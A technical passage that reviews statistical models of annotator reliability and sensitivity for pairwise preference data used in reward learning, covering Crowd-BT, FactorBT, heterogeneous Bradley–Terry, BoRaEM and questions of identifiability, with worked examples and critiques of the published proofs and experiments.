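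To test this, Bugakova and colleagues added simulated left-clickers to the reading-difficulty data until there were as many of them as real annotators. FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable, but the accuracy of the other methods, including Crowd-BT, did not. FactorBT was also the most accurate before any clickers were added, which suggests that the original annotators had some position bias too. The clickers probably hurt Crowd-BT because it assumes that annotators make errors independently. Each task presented its two passages as A and B, and the clickers always answered A, so they all gave the same answer on any task they shared.

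In their simulation with known parameters, the estimated scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores. The correlation between estimated and true values was 0.81 for the merit parameters, but only about 0.5 for the two layout reactions. The reported ranking accuracy is 0.51, which would be chance by their definition. That is inconsistent with a correlation of 0.92, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

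Two tests on search results give better evidence about when to prefer each model. In one, annotators compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google should have won. The annotators came from Yandex's own crowdsourcing platform, and some could recognise Yandex's design. As the researchers added left-clickers, only FactorBT and plain Bradley–Terry kept Google ahead throughout. Crowd-BT did worse than plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores differences between annotators, so estimating reliability with the wrong model of errors can be worse than not estimating it.

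The other test compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a spoiled version of the query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should have won. Half of the added clickers always chose left and half always chose Yandex. Only FactorBT and Crowd-BT picked the right winner, and Crowd-BT looked more stable. Bugakova and colleagues leave the reason for further study, but it probably lies in the test's design. Yandex was the better engine on every query, so the annotators who always chose it were always right. Crowd-BT could rate them as highly reliable and benefit from their votes, whereas FactorBT could attribute the same votes to a layout feature and would then have discounted them.

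## Skill as sensitivity to quality: heterogeneous Bradley–Terry and BoRaEM

Crowd-BT and FactorBT describe a weak annotator as someone who judges like everyone else most of the time and otherwise answers for some other reason. The sensitivity model describes a weak annotator as someone who judges every time but sees quality less clearly. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, write this as noise whose size depends on the annotator. Annotator $k$ perceives option A as having the reward

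$$r_A + \frac{\varepsilon_A}{\beta_k},$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ is a random error, and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, and the chance of picking A over B is $\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)$. With $\beta_k = 1$, that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units of reward. With $\beta_k = 0.5$ it is 3.6, which swamps a gap of 1 but not a gap of 8.

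### Easy questions separate the two models

The table gives the chance that an annotator picks the better option at different reward gaps.

| Reward gap | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability η = 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry (η = 1 or β = 1) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity β = 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

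Up to a gap of 2, the first two annotators are almost impossible to tell apart. At a gap of 4, one is right 79% of the time and hardly improves at larger gaps, while the other is right 88% of the time. Close calls therefore provide little evidence about which model fits, and the evidence has to come from errors on easy questions. Annotators who slip or misread instructions keep making those errors however easy the question is, while an annotator who only misses fine distinctions stops making them. The last row has no counterpart in Crowd-BT, where the best possible annotator follows the plain Bradley–Terry curve.

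Choosing the wrong model distorts the estimates. Suppose a careful annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula but hits the wrong key 5% of the time, and labels 100 easy pairs with a gap of 6. About 95 labels will be right, so the best-fitting sensitivity is $\log(95/5)/6$, or 0.49. The fitted model then predicts 62% accuracy at a gap of 1, where this annotator would achieve 71%, so a few slips on easy pairs make the model underestimate the annotator's skill on harder ones.

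The two models also treat surprising labels differently. In the sensitivity model, a label's pull on the reward gap is

$$\beta_k\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)\big),$$

with $\Delta$ measured as the chosen option's reward minus the other's. For an annotator with sensitivity 0.5, a label that contradicts a gap of 2 has a pull of 0.37, and one that contradicts a gap of 6 has a pull of 0.48. In Crowd-BT, by contrast, the pull of such labels from an annotator with reliability 0.9 fell from 0.43 to 0.02 as the gap grew. The sensitivity model lowers the volume of everything a weak annotator contributes, but it never concludes that a particular label was a slip. That makes it more exposed to occasional wild errors by good annotators, and less likely to lock in a wrong reward by dismissing the labels that contradict it.

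### The heterogeneous Thurstone family

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare noisy impressions of things rather than the things themselves. Jin and colleagues keep his account and let the amount of noise vary between annotators. With Gumbel errors this gives the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model, which is the sensitivity model above. With normally distributed errors it gives a heterogeneous version of what statisticians call Thurstone's Case V:

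$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta_k\Delta}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of 2 and a sensitivity of 1 this gives 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the logistic version.

Jin and colleagues object to Crowd-BT mainly because it adds a second kind of randomness. The Bradley–Terry formula already explains errors as noise in perceiving rewards, and Crowd-BT then flips some of the results. This is less tidy, and it makes Crowd-BT hard to extend beyond pairs, because it is much less clear what it would mean to flip a ranking of seven answers. The sensitivity model covers full rankings without any new assumption, since an annotator who perceives a noisy value for each answer can sort the answers by those values. This matters for data like InstructGPT's rankings, but it doesn't show that perceptual noise describes people's errors better.

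An annotator who works against the intended ranking has a negative sensitivity, but its magnitude still measures how well they can tell options apart. An annotator at −3 can reliably identify the better option and usually chooses the worse one on purpose, so their labels are more informative than those of an honest annotator at 0.5.

### Alternating gradient descent

Fitting the model means choosing rewards and sensitivities that minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)$ over the labels. Jin and colleagues average this loss within each annotator and then across annotators, so someone with ten labels counts as much in total as someone with a thousand. Ordinary maximum likelihood would weight every label equally.

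They prove that the loss is convex in the rewards when the sensitivities are fixed, and convex in the sensitivities when the rewards are fixed, provided that the noise distribution is log-concave, as the normal and Gumbel distributions are. Each half of the problem is therefore easy, because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. But the loss is not convex in the rewards and sensitivities together. For a single label with a sensitivity of 2 and a reward gap of 2, the product is 4 and the loss is 0.02. The loss is the same when both are −2. At the midpoint both are 0 and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex function can never be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

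The algorithm therefore updates both the rewards and the sensitivities in each round. It adjusts the rewards slightly to lower the loss, subtracts their mean so that they sum to zero, and adjusts the sensitivities slightly, also to lower the loss. Jin and colleagues start with every reward equal and every sensitivity at 1, assuming that most annotators are trustworthy. With equal rewards, there is no ranking yet for annotators to agree or disagree with, so the first step changes only the rewards, as in a plain Bradley–Terry fit. Over the following rounds, annotators who disagree with the emerging ranking lose sensitivity.

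#### How strong is the guarantee?

Jin and colleagues prove local linear convergence. "Linear" here means that the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round, and "local" means that the result only covers starting points near the truth. For $n$ items, $m$ annotators and $N$ comparisons in total, the squared error after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\|r^{(T)}-r^*\|^2 + \|\beta^{(T)}-\beta^*\|^2 \;\le\; d^2\rho^{\,T} + \Lambda\,\frac{n^2\log(4mn^2)}{N},$$

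where stars mark the true values, $d$ is the largest permitted starting distance, $\rho$ is below 1, and $\Lambda$ is a constant that depends on the true rewards and sensitivities. The first term disappears with more computation. The second disappears only with more data: twice as many comparisons halve it, while twice as many items require about four times as many comparisons to keep it level. For a single annotator the rate matches the best earlier bound that Jin and colleagues cite for plain Bradley–Terry.

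The bound's conditions are much stricter than anything in practice. The algorithm must start at a distance from the true reward vector of no more than half that vector's length, but the recommended start, with all rewards equal, is always at least one full length away. Another condition limits how large any single reward can be, and its constants imply that it requires more than 400,000 annotators per item even in the most favourable case. The bound also needs a rule that fixes the scale, which the algorithm lacks. Multiplying every true reward by 1.01 and dividing every true sensitivity by 1.01 changes no probability, so with unlimited data, an algorithm that started from the rescaled values would stay there and never approach the true ones.

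The theorem is therefore best read as describing how the algorithm behaves close to a solution. Jin and colleagues leave an initialization method with a theoretical guarantee to future work, and support their simple initialization with experiments.

### When sensitivities improved the ranking

Their simulations used 20 items with scores between 0 and 1 and nine annotators, three of whom were usually sharper than the other six. They drew the labels from the sensitivity model itself, repeated each setting 100 times, and measured Kendall's τ between the fitted and true rankings. Four of the settings show the pattern:

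| Sensitivities (3 sharp / 6 others) | Labels per annotator | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0.25 | about 304 | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | about 304 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| 10 / 0.25 | about 76 | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 / 1 | about 76 | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.702 |

Estimating skill helped considerably when annotators differed widely in skill. When the differences were small and labels were few, plain Bradley–Terry did slightly better, because the extra parameters added more noise than they removed. Crowd-BT almost matched the heterogeneous model even though its annotator model was wrong for these data. For ordering items, a method's ability to discount weak annotators seems to matter far more than how it describes their errors.

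Jin and colleagues then reversed the sensitivities of one sharp annotator and two others. With about 304 labels each and sensitivities of 10 and 0.25, plain Bradley–Terry fell to 0.614, while the heterogeneous model stayed at 0.966. With about 76 labels each and sensitivities of 5 and 0.25, the heterogeneous model averaged 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.380, compared with 0.805 and 0.051 without the reversed annotators. If about six of the 100 runs had ranked everything backwards, they would produce almost exactly this average and spread. Such failures would be a likely result of using a starting point that relies on a trustworthy majority when there is little data.

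In a test with real people, 199 Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two countries had more inhabitants. Each worker saw 16 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries. The best τ was 0.752 for plain Bradley–Terry, 0.771 for Crowd-BT and 0.790 for the heterogeneous model. These values correspond to 92, 93 and 94 pairs in the right order, so each improvement is a single pair. Some pairs were nearly impossible to judge, such as Ethiopia with 105 million people and the Philippines with 104.9 million.

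On the reading-difficulty data that Chen and colleagues collected for Crowd-BT, the best scores over four strengths of the virtual-item penalty were 0.347, 0.374 and 0.376. Choosing the best strength requires the correct answers, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a user without them has no standard for tuning the penalty. With no penalty, the scores were 0.330, 0.349 and 0.361, a somewhat clearer lead for the heterogeneous model.

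Xie and colleagues argue that if the sensitivity model generated the data and at least two annotators differ in sensitivity, then with enough data the heterogeneous fit gives rewards with lower variance than a fit that treats everyone alike, even though estimating the sensitivities uses some of the information in the labels. However, they note that the equal-skill fit generally doesn't converge to the true rewards. A fit that shrinks all its rewards towards zero can also have low variance, so comparing variances doesn't settle which fit is closer to the truth. The result is also for the limit of unlimited data, and the equal-skill model did better in Jin and colleagues' sparse simulation with mild differences between annotators.

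### BoRaEM, step by step

BoRaEM, the algorithm in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fits the same sensitivity model with EM. Its name comes from "Boltzmann-rational", the usual term for the model in research on learning rewards from human behaviour. Gradient descent needs many small steps because the logistic function has no simple formula for its best-fitting parameters. BoRaEM uses the Pólya-Gamma variable to turn each logistic term into a quadratic one, because quadratic problems can be solved exactly.

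Write $x_i = \beta_{k_i}\Delta_i$ for comparison $i$, where $k_i$ is its annotator and $\Delta_i$ is the chosen option's reward minus the rejected option's. The device rests on the identity

$$\sigma(x) = \tfrac12\, e^{x/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega x^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the density of a Pólya-Gamma variable. If $\omega$ were known, the log-likelihood of the label would be $x/2 - \omega x^2/2$ plus a constant. So BoRaEM treats $\omega$ as a latent variable. Unlike the latent variable in Crowd-BT or Dawid–Skene, it has no meaning in the world and doesn't record whether a label is correct.

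**The E-step** replaces each unknown $\omega_i$ with its average given the current estimates:

$$\bar\omega_i = \frac{\tanh(x_i/2)}{2x_i}, \qquad \text{or } \tfrac14 \text{ if } x_i = 0.$$

This is 0.25 at $x = 0$, 0.19 at $x = 2$ and 0.12 at $x = 4$. It is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so it doesn't depend on whether the label agrees with the current rewards.

**The M-step** then maximises the sum of the quadratic terms. Completing the square shows that this is a least-squares problem:

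$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i \bar\omega_i\left(\beta_{k_i}\Delta_i - \frac{1}{2\bar\omega_i}\right)^2.$$

Each label has a target for the product of sensitivity and gap. The target is 2 when the current product is 0, and 2.6 when it is 2 or −2. The target is always positive, so a label that contradicts the current rewards pulls them towards the option the annotator chose. BoRaEM fits the products to their targets by alternately updating the sensitivities and the rewards.

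#### Updating the sensitivities

With the rewards held fixed, each annotator's best sensitivity is

$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i}{2\sum_i \bar\omega_i\,\Delta_i^2},$$

where the sums run over that annotator's comparisons. Suppose an annotator has a current sensitivity of 1 and four labels. Three agree with the current rewards, at gaps of 3, 1 and 1, and the fourth contradicts a gap of 2. The numerator is $3+1+1-2 = 3$ and the denominator is 5.16, so the sensitivity drops to 0.58. If the rewards stayed the same, further rounds would give 0.47 and 0.45, and the value would settle at 0.44.

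Without a prior, an annotator whose few labels all agree with the rewards would get an infinite sensitivity, just as Crowd-BT rated half its annotators as perfect. BoRaEM prevents this with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which reduces the first update in the example from 0.58 to 0.42. The prior pulls sensitivity towards zero, so annotators with little data count as near-guessers until their labels show otherwise. This is cautious, but when most annotators label only a few pairs, it gives most of them little weight.

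#### Updating the rewards

With the sensitivities held fixed, the best rewards solve a system of linear equations $Hr = b$, with one equation per item:

$$H_{jl} = -\!\!\sum_{i:\; j \text{ against } l}\!\!\beta_{k_i}^2\bar\omega_i, \qquad H_{jj} = -\sum_{l\neq j}H_{jl}, \qquad b_j = \frac12\Big(\sum_{i:\; j \text{ won}}\beta_{k_i} - \sum_{i:\; j \text{ lost}}\beta_{k_i}\Big).$$

The equations act like a network of springs, in which each comparison joins two items with a spring of stiffness $\beta^2\bar\omega$ and pushes the winner up and the loser down with a force of $\beta/2$. If an annotator with sensitivity 1 prefers A and one with sensitivity 0.5 prefers B, the net force on the gap is $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. Starting from equal rewards, the total stiffness is $0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125$, so the new gap is $0.25/0.3125 = 0.8$ in favour of A. Repeating the update brings it to 0.84. A negative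 sensitivity reverses the force but leaves the stiffness unchanged, so a vote for B from such an annotator raises A.

The system has a unique zero-mean solution if comparisons from annotators with non-zero sensitivity connect all the items. For stability, BoRaEM adds a small penalty on large rewards. After several alternations, it rescales the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1, adjusts the sensitivities to compensate, and recomputes every $\bar\omega_i$. It stops when the average log-likelihood improves by less than one millionth.

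The implementation starts with all rewards at zero and all sensitivities at 0.8. A reimplementation should update the rewards first, although the published pseudocode lists the sensitivities first. If the sensitivities are updated while all reward gaps are still zero, the sensitivity formula with its prior returns zero for every annotator, and neither the rewards nor the sensitivities can change after that.

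### What BoRaEM's guarantee covers

The convergence analysis uses a matrix $X = \beta r^\top$, where each entry is one annotator's sensitivity (row) times one item's reward (column). Every row is a multiple of $r^\top$, so the matrix has rank one. Each comparison gives information about the difference between two entries in one row. Recovering a low-rank matrix from such partial measurements is a well-studied problem called matrix sensing, and under suitable conditions its local minima are all close to the best solution.

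*Finding the Signal in the Spam* combines three results. First, under sampling conditions, every local minimum of a single M-step lies within a bounded distance of that step's global minimum. Second, the alternation inside the M-step converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero. Third, each round of EM raises the likelihood, and the full algorithm converges to a stationary point of the likelihood. None of these results guarantees that this point is the global maximum or that the rewards there are close to the true ones. Even solving every M-step exactly would not guarantee either, because each M-step depends on weights computed from the previous estimates.

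The sampling conditions behind the first result are also hard to accept. The theorem assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, whereas the software rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1. It also assumes that no sensitivity exceeds 1. Under these two bounds, even the best annotator would choose the better option at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must grow with the number of annotators times the number of items. In the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons. With the constants from the proof, the theorem requires millions of comparisons for each combination of an annotator and an item. Yet it also assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. This limits each annotator to fewer comparisons than there are items, so no dataset can satisfy both requirements.

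The argument has two further gaps. First, the proof of the key lemma bounds the measurement error for one fixed matrix, but matrix-sensing results require the bound to hold for all low-rank matrices at once, which normally takes an extra step. Second, the permitted distance from the global minimum is small only if a rank-one matrix nearly meets every label's target, which noisy labels prevent because they conflict with one another. The ordinary EM property that the likelihood never decreases still holds.

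### How BoRaEM performed

In the larger dataset, IMDB-WIKI-SbS, 4,091 annotators judged which of two faces was older, using 9,150 photographs of people whose real ages are known. The other dataset is a slightly smaller version of the reading-difficulty data, with 472 passages and 11,763 comparisons.

| Method | Faces: accuracy | Faces: seconds | Reading: accuracy | Reading: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
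| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 | 68.04% | 1.4 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 | 70.02% | 84 |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 169 | 69.47% | 101 |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone, normal noise | 79.17% | 41 | 69.30% | 46 |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry | 79.20% | 83 | 69.53% | 78 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 6.6 | 69.59% | 8.3 |

BoRaEM and Jin and colleagues' heterogeneous Bradley–Terry method fit the same model, so their accuracy is nearly identical, as expected. BoRaEM's advantage is speed. It runs about 13 times as fast on the faces and 9 times as fast on the reading passages. On the faces, no annotator model gained more than 0.2 percentage points over ignoring annotators. The dataset's creators had already removed spammers with test questions about pairs with large age differences, so there was little left to correct.

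The reading data do not show which annotator model is better. Crowd-BT performs better here, but the heterogeneous model did marginally better in Jin and colleagues' experiments, and three versions of it did clearly better when Xie and colleagues used the same data. Implementation and tuning apparently matter as much as the choice of model.

A second set of tests added artificial spammers to the real annotators, up to 44% of the enlarged pool. The spammers chose at random, always chose one side, or gave reversed answers, and one version mixed all three types. On the faces, BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous Thurstone methods degraded least as spammers were added, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Plain Bradley–Terry degraded much more, as did Rank Centrality, which ranks items by a random walk over the comparisons, and BARP, which corrects for annotators' biases towards groups of items. These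 results are good evidence that sensitivity estimates protect a ranking from a large minority of bad annotators. But the original annotators outnumbered the spammers even at 44%, so the tests did not challenge the assumption that most annotators are trustworthy.

The simulations may show only that BoRaEM can recover the order of the items up to a complete reversal, while a developer also needs to know which end of the ranking is better. They draw each annotator's sensitivity at random between −1 and 1, so about half the annotators are adversarial and chance decides whether they outweigh the rest. An algorithm with no outside information should then return the ranking backwards in about half the runs, yet the reported performance of the annotator models stays high. In a separate test on the faces, performance was identical whether every sensitivity started at a positive value or at its negative,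 although the two starts should produce opposite rankings. Both results suggest that the evaluation corrects the direction of the ranking or ignores it.

In simulations without adversaries and with sensitivities drawn between 0 and 1, methods that ignore annotators were more accurate on sparse data than BoRaEM, the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model or Crowd-BT, because each annotator labeled too few pairs for a good estimate of their sensitivity. With 100 items, 500 annotators and only a few thousand comparisons, each annotator labeled about four to ten pairs.

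## What comparisons can and cannot determine

More labels per annotator would probably improve BoRaEM's poor results on sparse data, but they would not reveal which end of the ranking is the top. These two kinds of problem can be separated by considering unlimited data, where each annotator judges each of their pairs so often that a developer knows the exact choice probabilities. A quantity is identifiable if those probabilities determine it uniquely, apart from stated harmless changes. If two different sets of rewards and capabilities predict the same probabilities, no algorithm can choose between them using comparisons alone.

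### Shift, scale and sign

In the sensitivity model, the log-odds that annotator $k$ prefers A to B are

$$\log\frac{P_k}{1-P_k} = \beta_k\,(r_A - r_B).$$

Unlimited data determine exactly these products of sensitivity and reward difference, and nothing else. Replacing every reward $r$ with $ar+b$ and every sensitivity $\beta_k$ with $\beta_k/a$, for any nonzero $a$ and any constant $b$, leaves every choice probability the same, because $b$ cancels in the difference and $a$ cancels in the product.

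The shift $b$ is harmless, because only differences in reward affect which answer is better. A positive $a$ preserves the ranking of answers and the ratios between annotators' sensitivities, but it changes the scale, so a sensitivity of 1 has no meaning until the unit of reward is fixed. A negative $a$ reverses the ranking and makes every aligned annotator appear to prefer worse answers. This sign ambiguity is the dangerous one, because a system trained on the reversed reward would learn to produce the worst answers.

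Suppose annotators 1 and 2 both compare A with B, with log-odds of 2 and 1, so they choose A 88% and 73% of the time. Then $\beta_1\Delta = 2$ and $\beta_2\Delta = 1$, so $\beta_1/\beta_2 = 2$, which means annotator 1 is twice as sensitive as annotator 2. But the reward gap $\Delta$ could be 2, with sensitivities of 1 and 0.5, or 20, with sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.05. It could also be −2, with sensitivities of −1 and −0.5, in which case B is better and both annotators tend to pick the worse answer.

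If the annotators share no pair, even the ratio can be free. Let annotator 1 compare only A with B, with log-odds of 2, and annotator 2 only B with C, with log-odds of 1. All of these solutions fit perfectly:

| $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $r_A-r_B$ | $r_B-r_C$ | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | A, B, C |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | A, C, B |
| 1 | −0.25 | 2 | −4 | C, A, B |

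A developer who knows that both annotators are aligned can rule out the last two rows. The first two rows remain possible, and they differ on whether B is closer in quality to A or to C.

### When overlap fixes the rest

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that shift, scale and sign are the only ambiguities left in the sensitivity model if the comparisons overlap enough. Their theorem has two conditions, both of which ignore annotators with zero sensitivity:

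1. A chain of comparisons connects every item to every other.
2. A chain of shared pairs connects every annotator to every other. Each link is a pair that both annotators have judged and whose two rewards differ.

The proof shows that if two solutions, $(r,\beta)$ and $(r',\beta')$, predict the same probabilities, then one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other.

The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so equal probabilities mean equal products: $\beta_k\Delta = \beta'_k\Delta'$ on every pair that annotator $k$ judged. For each annotator, the second solution's gaps are therefore the first solution's gaps multiplied by a constant, $a_k = \beta_k/\beta'_k$. If annotators $k$ and $l$ share a pair with a non-zero gap, then $\Delta'/\Delta$ on that pair equals both $a_k$ and $a_l$, so the two constants are the same. The chain of shared pairs carries this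 to every annotator, which leaves one constant $a$ for the whole dataset. Adding up gaps along the chain of comparisons then gives $r' = ar + b$ for every item, and $\beta'_k = \beta_k/a$ follows. (An annotator who guesses and has only judged tied pairs is an exception that the theorem overlooks, because their sensitivity has no effect on their choices.)

Hosseini and colleagues also divide all sensitivities by the largest one in absolute value. This fixes the scale, leaving only the shift and the choice between a ranking and its reverse undetermined.

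The second condition is stronger than necessary. Let annotator 1 compare A with B and B with C, with log-odds of 2 and 1, and let annotator 2 compare only A with C, with log-odds of 1.5. They share no pair. But annotator 1's two answers add up:

$$\beta_1(r_A-r_C) = \beta_1(r_A-r_B)+\beta_1(r_B-r_C) = 3,$$

and annotator 2's answer gives $\beta_2(r_A-r_C) = 1.5$, so $\beta_1/\beta_2 = 2$. It is enough for both annotators to have connected the same two items, directly or through others, as long as those items have different rewards.

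Counting unknowns can show that the data are insufficient. With $n$ items and $K$ annotators there are $n+K$ unknowns, and fixing the shift and scale removes two. Each combination of an annotator and a pair supplies at most one useful number, so identification requires at least $n+K-2$ combinations. The example above, with three items and two annotators, needs three numbers and has exactly three. If three annotators each judged a different pair from A, B and C, they would also supply three numbers, but the model would need four.

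The first condition always fails for language models, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. This does little harm, because the constant $a$ comes from the annotators and can still be the same for the whole dataset, while each prompt gets its own shift $b$. Rewards then rank the answers to each prompt and measure the gaps between them in common units, but they can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another.

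### Reliability and small gaps

Crowd-BT's formula looks as if it might escape the scale ambiguity, because reliability is a probability and can't grow without limit. Rearranging it makes the comparison easier:

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \tfrac12 + (2\eta_k-1)\left(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\right).$$

The factor $2\eta_k-1$ is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for one who guesses at random and −1 for one who reverses every preference. Replacing every $\Delta$ with $-\Delta$ and every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ changes the sign of both factors and leaves the probability unchanged, so the sign ambiguity remains. The exact scale ambiguity is gone because $\sigma(\Delta)$ levels off, so an annotator's accuracy on a very easy pair is their reliability, $\eta_k$.

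On hard pairs the scale ambiguity nearly returns. When the gap is small, $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$ is close to $\Delta/4$, and the formula becomes

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac14(2\eta_k-1)\Delta,$$

which again depends only on a product. Suppose that A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2, and a perfect annotator judges all three pairs. They choose the better answer 55.0% of the time on the first two pairs and 59.9% of the time on A against C. An annotator with reliability 0.75 would have the same 55.0% on the first two pairs if the gaps were 0.404, and would then choose A over C 59.6% of the time. Even if the first two figures were known exactly, it would take more than 100,000 labels on the third pair to tell 59.9% from 59.6% with reasonable confidence. With gaps of 2 there is no such problem. The perfect annotator is right 88% of the time, which an annotator with reliability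 0.75 can never achieve.

A dataset of closely matched pairs may reveal almost nothing about annotator reliability in practice, even if reliability is identifiable in theory. Most of the evidence about reliability comes from easy pairs, although they contribute little to the ranking.

This problem appears in *REALM*, which treats an annotator's label as following the language model's own prediction with probability $e_k$, the annotator's expertise, and as a uniformly random guess otherwise. With $K$ possible labels, the probability of label $y$ is $e_k\,p(y)+(1-e_k)/K$, where $p(y)$ is the model's predicted probability. With two labels this becomes $\tfrac12+e_k(p-\tfrac12)$, which is the rearranged Crowd-BT formula with $e_k = 2\eta_k-1$. An annotator who is right 90% of the time therefore has a reliability of 0.9 and an expertise of 0.8. On PIQA, which has two options per question, such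 an annotator received an expertise estimate of only 0.28, which would mean an accuracy of at most 64%. When two of the three annotators were right 90% of the time, both received expertise estimates of 0.44. *REALM* describes expertise on binary tasks as "only weakly identifiable", because random guessing and the model's prediction are hardest to tell apart there.

The trained model degraded much less than the estimates did. On two crowdsourced text-classification datasets with two possible labels each, *REALM* beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points when each item had a single label. A rough ranking of the annotators seems to be enough for this improvement.

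### Three annotators and their agreement rates

When annotators judge the same pairs, a developer can sometimes calculate their reliabilities without fitting any rewards. Assume, as Dawid and Skene did, that each pair has one correct answer and that annotators make errors independently of one another. Annotators $k$ and $l$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_{kl} = \eta_k\eta_l + (1-\eta_k)(1-\eta_l), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A_{kl}-1 = (2\eta_k-1)(2\eta_l-1).$$

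Write $c_k$ for $2\eta_k-1$. Suppose that annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

$$c_1c_2 = 0.48, \qquad c_1c_3 = 0.32, \qquad c_2c_3 = 0.24.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives $c_1^2 = 0.48\times0.32/0.24 = 0.64$, so $c_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, then $c_2 = 0.6$ and $c_3 = 0.4$, and the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it is −0.8, all three signs flip and the reliabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both sets of reliabilities produce the same agreement rates, so those rates cannot determine which set is correct.

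The calculation requires three annotators, none of whom performs at chance. Two annotators provide only the first equation, and reliabilities of 1 and 0.74 satisfy it as well as 0.9 and 0.8 do. How often each annotator picks the left option doesn't help, because even a perfect annotator picks it half the time when the options are in random order. A third annotator who guesses at random adds nothing, since $c_3 = 0$ reduces the second and third equations to $0=0$.

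It is also fragile, because it divides by a product that may be small. With 100 shared pairs, the agreement between annotators 2 and 3 could easily be 57% instead of 62%, only one standard error lower. Then $c_1^2$ would be about 1.1, and annotator 1's reliability would exceed 1. Methods that fit all the labels together avoid impossible values, but they are limited by the same shortage of evidence.

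The assumption that annotators err independently is the most likely to fail. With three annotators, there is almost no way to check it, because three reliabilities can usually fit the three pairwise agreement rates whether or not the assumption holds. Four annotators give six agreement rates but only four reliabilities, so a bad fit can reveal some violations, though a misconception shared by all four might still be mistaken for skill.

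Close calls also lower agreement, even among reliable annotators. Three annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly have a reliability of 1 in Crowd-BT, but on pairs with a gap of 2, any two of them agree only 79% of the time, and the calculation assigns each a reliability of 0.88. That is their accuracy on these pairs, which depends on the difficulty of the pairs as well as on the annotators. If difficulty varies, their errors also cluster on the hard pairs and are no longer independent across the dataset. Agreement rates can still rank the annotators, but separating skill from difficulty requires a model of the gaps.

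### When sensitivity changes from pair to pair

The models so far give each annotator a single number. In reality people look more closely at some pairs than at others, and some differences are harder to notice than others of the same size. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives each pair its own sensitivity, which he calls attention, and its own default $d$, a tendency to choose one option for reasons unrelated to reward:

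$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = d_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(r_A-r_B), \qquad \beta_{AB}\ge 0.$$

If annotators choose answer A over answer B 52% of the time, the two answers may be almost equally good. Or A may be much better, but in a way annotators can see only by checking a footnote, which hardly any of them do. Plain Bradley–Terry always treats a near-even split as a sign that the answers are almost equally good. The second possibility matters more for safety, because a fluent answer with a subtle but serious error would nearly tie with a correct one.

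Xing shows that under this model, comparisons determine nothing about the rewards. Any rewards and attention values fit the data perfectly if each default is set to the observed log-odds minus $\beta_{AB}(r_A-r_B)$. If all defaults are zero, the majority choice on each compared pair shows which option is better, but not by how much. For example, log-odds of 1 could come from a reward gap of 1 with an attention of 1, or from a gap of 10 with an attention of 0.1.

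More labels and larger networks can't solve this, since the solutions have the same likelihood at any sample size. A prior can pick one of them, but data will never correct that choice.

Ignoring differences in attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and attention differs between the three pairs. At one of the scales he considers, annotators choose the better option 60% of the time on A against B, 60% on A against C, and 88% on B against C. Although the majority is correct on every pair, a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of labels on each pair gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. The fit ranks B above A because annotators choose B over C much more often than they choose A over C.

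Annotator identities can help with part of this. If the A comparisons happened to go to less sensitive people, a model with one sensitivity per annotator could be used to estimate their sensitivity from their other comparisons. That model could not account for a person who pays attention to some pairs and not to others.

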